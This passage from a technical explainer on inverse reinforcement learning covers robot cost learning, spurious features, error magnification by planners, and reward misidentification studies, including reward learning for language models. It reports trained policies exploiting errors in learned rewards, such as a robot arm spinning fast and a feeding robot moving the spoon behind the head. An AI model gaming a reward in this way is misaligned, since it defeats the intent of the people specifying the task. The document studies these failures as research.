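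The best version fits linear functions until they stop improving the result, then fits one tree. As in MMPBoost, the tree's output becomes a new feature, and later linear rounds can adjust its weight. In the three-route example, let h(x) be 1 below a brightness of 0.3 and −1 above it. The log-cost

s(x) = −1.25 + 2.5x + h(x)

is 0 for trees, −1 for the road and 0 for rocks, exactly as after LEARCH's two rounds. For a brightness of 0.65 it is −0.625, so the new route costs 2.14 and the robot stays on the road. The linear term makes the cost rise gradually between road and rocks instead of jumping at an arbitrary point. This is only a more cautious guess, since the demonstration contains no information about how the cost changes between 0.5 and 0.9. Ratliff and colleagues note that engineers' own cost functions often had a similar form, mostly linear with a few special cases.

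### Incidental features

More features also give a flexible learner more ways to explain the same behaviour. Suppose the robot's map also marks which cells lie beside a power line, and on the original map the line happens to follow the road. In its first round, LEARCH can separate the road from the trees by brightness or by the power line. If it picks the power line, the road costs 3.03 after one round and each alternative costs 6.59, so the robot already reproduces the demonstration, which took two rounds with brightness. On a new map where the line crosses the rocks instead, the rocks cost 2.43 and the road 8.24, so the robot drives over the rocks.

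A single split was enough to produce this mistake. Limiting a model to simple functions doesn't reliably prevent it, because the incidental feature may give the simplest explanation.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested for this kind of error in Objectworld, where only two colours of object affect the reward, by adding more irrelevant colours. Their deep network and the Gaussian process method both performed well, but the network overfitted very slightly more as the number of irrelevant colours grew, a result whose figures they omitted for lack of space. They explain that the network used its spare capacity to fit the noise these colours introduced, and they left stronger remedies to future work. The objects were placed at random, so an irrelevant colour could match the true reward only by chance, whereas real roads and power lines often run together.

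### Why planning magnifies errors

A planner picks the route with the lowest learned cost. A route can have a low learned cost because it is good or because the learner underestimated its cost, and the more routes there are to choose from, the more likely the planner is to find one whose cost is badly underestimated.

Suppose the learned cost of the road is correct, at 8. A new map offers 100 other routes that each really cost 10, and their learned costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 90 per cent of the time, at least one of the 100 will appear to cost less than 8, and the robot will leave the road for a route that really costs 10. With only ten alternatives, this happens about 21 per cent of the time. The errors have the same distribution in both cases, so a test that averaged them over all routes would not detect the difference.

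If the learned cost of every route is within ε of its true cost, the true cost of the route the robot chooses is at most 2ε above that of the best route. In the worst case, the learner overestimates the best route by ε and underestimates the chosen one by ε. A small *average* error guarantees much less. If a route makes up a share p of the test data, an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/p on that route. With an average error of 0.1, the cost of a route that makes up 1 per cent of the data could be wrong by 10. The average places no limit on the error for a route that is absent from the data.

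Most IRL methods have some protection against this, because they run a planner or a policy during training and correct the costs that cause its mistakes, as LEARCH did with the rocks in its second round. But the correction only works for ground that the planner can reach during training, and the original map had no cells of brightness 0.65. A method that fits a reward to a fixed dataset and optimises it only afterwards lacks this protection.

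### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what happens in that case. Their data were comparisons between pairs of trajectories, not demonstrations. The model assumes that someone who compares trajectories A and B prefers B with probability

exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

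where r is the total reward. This is the maximum entropy formula with only two paths in the partition function. The researchers used a known reward to label over 52,000 pairs, fitted a neural network to the labels, and then trained a simulated robot on the learned reward:

| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
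| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the much better policy trained on the true reward. The poor results therefore came from the learned reward, not from a failure to optimise it.

In the reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun at high speed. Faster movement correlated slightly with higher reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. By spinning, the arm reached speeds far above those in the data, and the small weight then produced a large reward. In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward reducing the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. Both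 fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

Removing joint angles and speeds from the network's inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task, and performance got steadily worse as more of these irrelevant inputs were left in. Removing inputs didn't help with the feeding task, because the spoon's position, which the network had used in the wrong way, is relevant to that task.

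Removing relevant inputs also hurt performance. When the network couldn't observe the food on the spoon, feeding success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot with the same limited inputs succeeded 99 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task. The network had put too much weight on the relevant inputs that remained and some weight on irrelevant joint movements.

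Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they show the problem, so the results don't indicate how common it is. The comparisons were also fixed before the robot began to train. An IRL method that ran the policy while learning the reward would have found the spinning arm during training and could have lowered the reward for it.

### Rewards that work only near the demonstrations

However, running a policy during training doesn't guarantee that the reward will generalise. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested several maximum entropy methods on a task where a point has to move to the centre of a plane. Each method received four five-step demonstrations that approached the centre from different directions. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the demonstrated paths, which formed an X, and uniformly low elsewhere. A new policy that starts between the arms of the X therefore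 gets no indication of which way to go.

BC-IRL, the method that Szot and colleagues propose, judges a reward by the behaviour it produces. It repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy slightly under the current reward.
2. Compare the actions of the improved policy with the demonstrator's actions in the same states.
3. Calculate how each parameter of the reward influenced the policy's actions through step 1, and change the parameters to reduce the difference.

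The policy explores during training, so the reward has to provide guidance wherever the policy goes. In this task BC-IRL learned a reward shaped like a bowl around the goal. The researchers then fixed each learned reward and trained new policies on it. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of a run:

| Method | Policy from reward training | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
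|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Guided Cost Learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Maximum entropy, exact partition function | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Guided Cost Learning produced a perfect policy during training, but the reward it learned could not train another perfect policy, even from the same starting points. In its earlier pouring experiment, success also dropped sharply when the researchers trained a new policy on the finished cost. The averages for AIRL and exact maximum entropy from new starting points are very uncertain, with standard errors of 0.78 and 0.62.

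AIRL's reward was less wrong than these results suggest. With three times as much training, a new policy found the centre of the X and ended at a squared distance of 0.08. The reward was highest in nearly the right place, but it gave too little guidance on how to get there. This is a serious drawback for a robot that learns by trial and error, but much less serious for a planner that can search the whole map.

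Szot and colleagues also trained rewards on 100 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm reaching for points in a cube 0.2 metres wide, then tested them on larger cubes. They compared new policies trained on the learned rewards with the original policies, used without further training. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Width of test cube (m) | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | AIRL policy | Behavioural cloning |
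|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 96 | 89 | 86 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 94 | 57 | 56 |
| 0.55 | 76 | 34 | 38 | 35 |

In the middle row, both rewards transferred much better than either policy, which supports one of the main arguments for IRL. In the largest cube, which has about 21 times the volume of the training cube, AIRL's reward was no better than its policy. All the tasks involved reaching a point, and a smooth, bowl-shaped reward works well for that. The tests don't show whether BC-IRL would also do better on objectives with sharp boundaries, such as staying on a narrow road.

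### Restraints

Many IRL methods limit flexibility in some way. Boosting can stop early, before the cost function becomes too complex. Ratliff and colleagues add that complexity grows more slowly if each h is a weak learner, such as a small tree. These limits help against noise because a pattern shared by many demonstrations affects the gradient much more than a single slip does. They don't help with the fourth route, because with splits at 0.3 and 0.7, the new cells have the same cost as road cells after every round, so the four-cell route always costs four-fifths as much as the road.

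Neural networks have their own safeguards against overfitting. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (2021) reports using three, even with 8,000 demonstrations per task: a penalty on large weights, dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers. These make it harder for a network to memorise individual demonstrations, but they can't show that the power line is irrelevant if it follows the road in every demonstration.

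Leaving out the power line as an input would solve that problem, but someone has to know that it is irrelevant, and the feeding robot shows how much harm leaving out the wrong input can do. If nobody knows which features matter, varied demonstrations can help. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) adds a penalty based on causal invariance, the idea that a feature which really affects the reward should have the same effect across different sources of data. If some demonstrations came from places where the power line leaves the road, a reward based on the line would fail there. Ovinnikov and colleagues report that the penalty led to better policies when they used the learned rewards for training in environments with changed dynamics.

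Another approach is to train several models and combine them. Ratliff and colleagues usually averaged several small neural networks so that the result depended less on any single training run. Disagreement between the models can also serve as a warning. But if every model fits its trees to the three routes and splits at the midpoint, they all split at 0.7 and rate the fourth route as good.

A Bayesian learner keeps every cost function that fits, weighted by its probability given the data. All second splits between 0.5 and 0.9 explain the demonstration equally well, so if they were equally likely beforehand, they still are. The split then has a 62.5 per cent chance of being above 0.65, where the new route has a cost of 1.47, and a 37.5 per cent chance of being below it, where the cost is 4. The expected cost is 2.42, so a robot that minimises expected cost stays on the road, even though the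 new route probably has a lower cost. This result depends on the initial probabilities, which don't come from the data. Wulfmeier and colleagues interpret the weight penalty in their deep network as a set of initial probabilities, but their training returns only the most probable network, which loses the information about uncertainty.

A planner can use this information to avoid places where the learned reward is uncertain. Triest and colleagues' off-road vehicle did this in its cautious setting and steered round the unfamiliar traffic cones. Directly penalising the robot for leaving the training data is less reliable. Tien and colleagues tried this, using a second network to estimate how far the robot's behaviour had moved from the data. Performance got even worse because the robot also exploited the second network's errors.

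### Tests

The simplest test is to withhold some demonstrations and check whether the learned reward predicts them. Arora and Doshi recommend this as an alternative to inverse learning error, which requires knowing the true reward. The test is stronger if a planner has to reproduce the withheld paths, as in Ratliff and colleagues' validation, because the planner's routes can reveal ground that was assigned too low a cost. Tien and colleagues tested their networks only on ranking pairs of existing trajectories, and accuracy on that task was a poor guide to behaviour. With noisy labels, some networks with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse policies than networks that were trained on less data and reached 98.5 per cent. Neither test can detect errors about ground that is missing from both the training and the withheld demonstrations.

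Changing the environment is a harder test. The AIRL experiments moved a wall or disabled a robot's legs, and Szot and colleagues changed the starts and goals. Such tests should train a new policy from scratch, because otherwise a good result may come from what the old policy had already learned, as with Guided Cost Learning. They also need a measure of success independent of the learned reward, such as whether the arm reached its target, since a robot that exploits an error in the learned reward still scores highly on it.

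Researchers can also inspect the reward itself. Tien and colleagues calculated how the learned reward changes with each input and found that it rose with joint speed, which explained the spinning arm. Decision trees are easier to read. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) uses one as the reward for three simulated fast-jet tasks: joining another aircraft's flight path, chasing it and approaching a runway. Each reward comes with the list of rules that produced it, and Bewley and colleagues report that these trees can compete with neural networks. The trees were also learned from comparisons, but known formulas generated the comparisons in place of pilots, and engineers had chosen 30 features that included everything those formulas needed.

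When the true reward is known, a distance such as EPIC can measure a learned reward's error, but the result depends on which states the researcher compares. Tien and colleagues found that rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels when measured on the training data, but further from it on the states the robot visited after optimising the learned reward.

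### Recovering the reward behind a language model

Researchers have begun to apply IRL to language models, treating the text that a model writes as its behaviour. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained four small models, with 135 to 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The reward came from a public toxicity classifier, so they knew which reward IRL should recover. For each model family, they collected 20,000 pairs of texts, each pair containing the original model's and the trained model's responses to the same prompt, and assumed that the trained model's text had the higher reward. Each text counts as a single action, so there is no planning problem to solve.

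Standard maximum-margin and maximum entropy methods give every pair the same importance. Patel and colleagues' failure-aware version concentrates on "failures", meaning pairs for which the current reward gives the wrong order or nearly equal scores. It requires a larger margin for these pairs or gives them more weight. Some versions find failures from the scores alone, and others also use true toxicity labels. The table shows the results for the largest model. F1 measures how well the reward classifies texts, with 1 as a perfect score, and the STARC distance measures how far the reward is from the classifier's scores:

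| Method | F1 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Failure-aware margin, with labels | 0.749 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Failure-aware entropy, with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failure-aware margin, no labels | 0.770 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failure-aware entropy, no labels | 0.802 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

Patel and colleagues found that, without labels, the failure-aware rewards were the best classifiers but were further from the known reward than the standard ones. The distances also varied more between training runs for all four failure-aware versions. These results contradict their claims that the version without labels recovered the known reward most faithfully and that results varied less between runs. Even the best distance, 0.628, is far from exact recovery.

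The failure-aware reward helped reproduce the behaviour. When the researchers retrained an original model, about 6 per cent of its output was toxic with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9 per cent with a standard IRL reward and 4 per cent with the classifier itself.

Patel and colleagues also claim to prove that attention to failures makes the reward less ambiguous. For the margin method, they show that fewer sets of weights satisfy the constraints when failures need a larger margin. But, as in maximum-margin planning, scaling up the weights is enough to meet a larger margin. Doubling weights that satisfy a margin of 0.8 on every pair gives a margin of 1.6 without changing how they rank the texts, so the larger margin rules out small weights but doesn't rule out any ranking. With a penalty on large weights, the larger margin could change which ranking the learner chooses, but the other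 rankings would still fit the data.

For maximum entropy, the proof shows that fewer weights keep the training loss below a fixed threshold when failures count for more. Counting every pair twice would have the same effect without adding information. Counting failures more also adds no information, because they come from pairs the learner already has. True toxicity labels do add information, and the two versions that used them came closest to the known reward.
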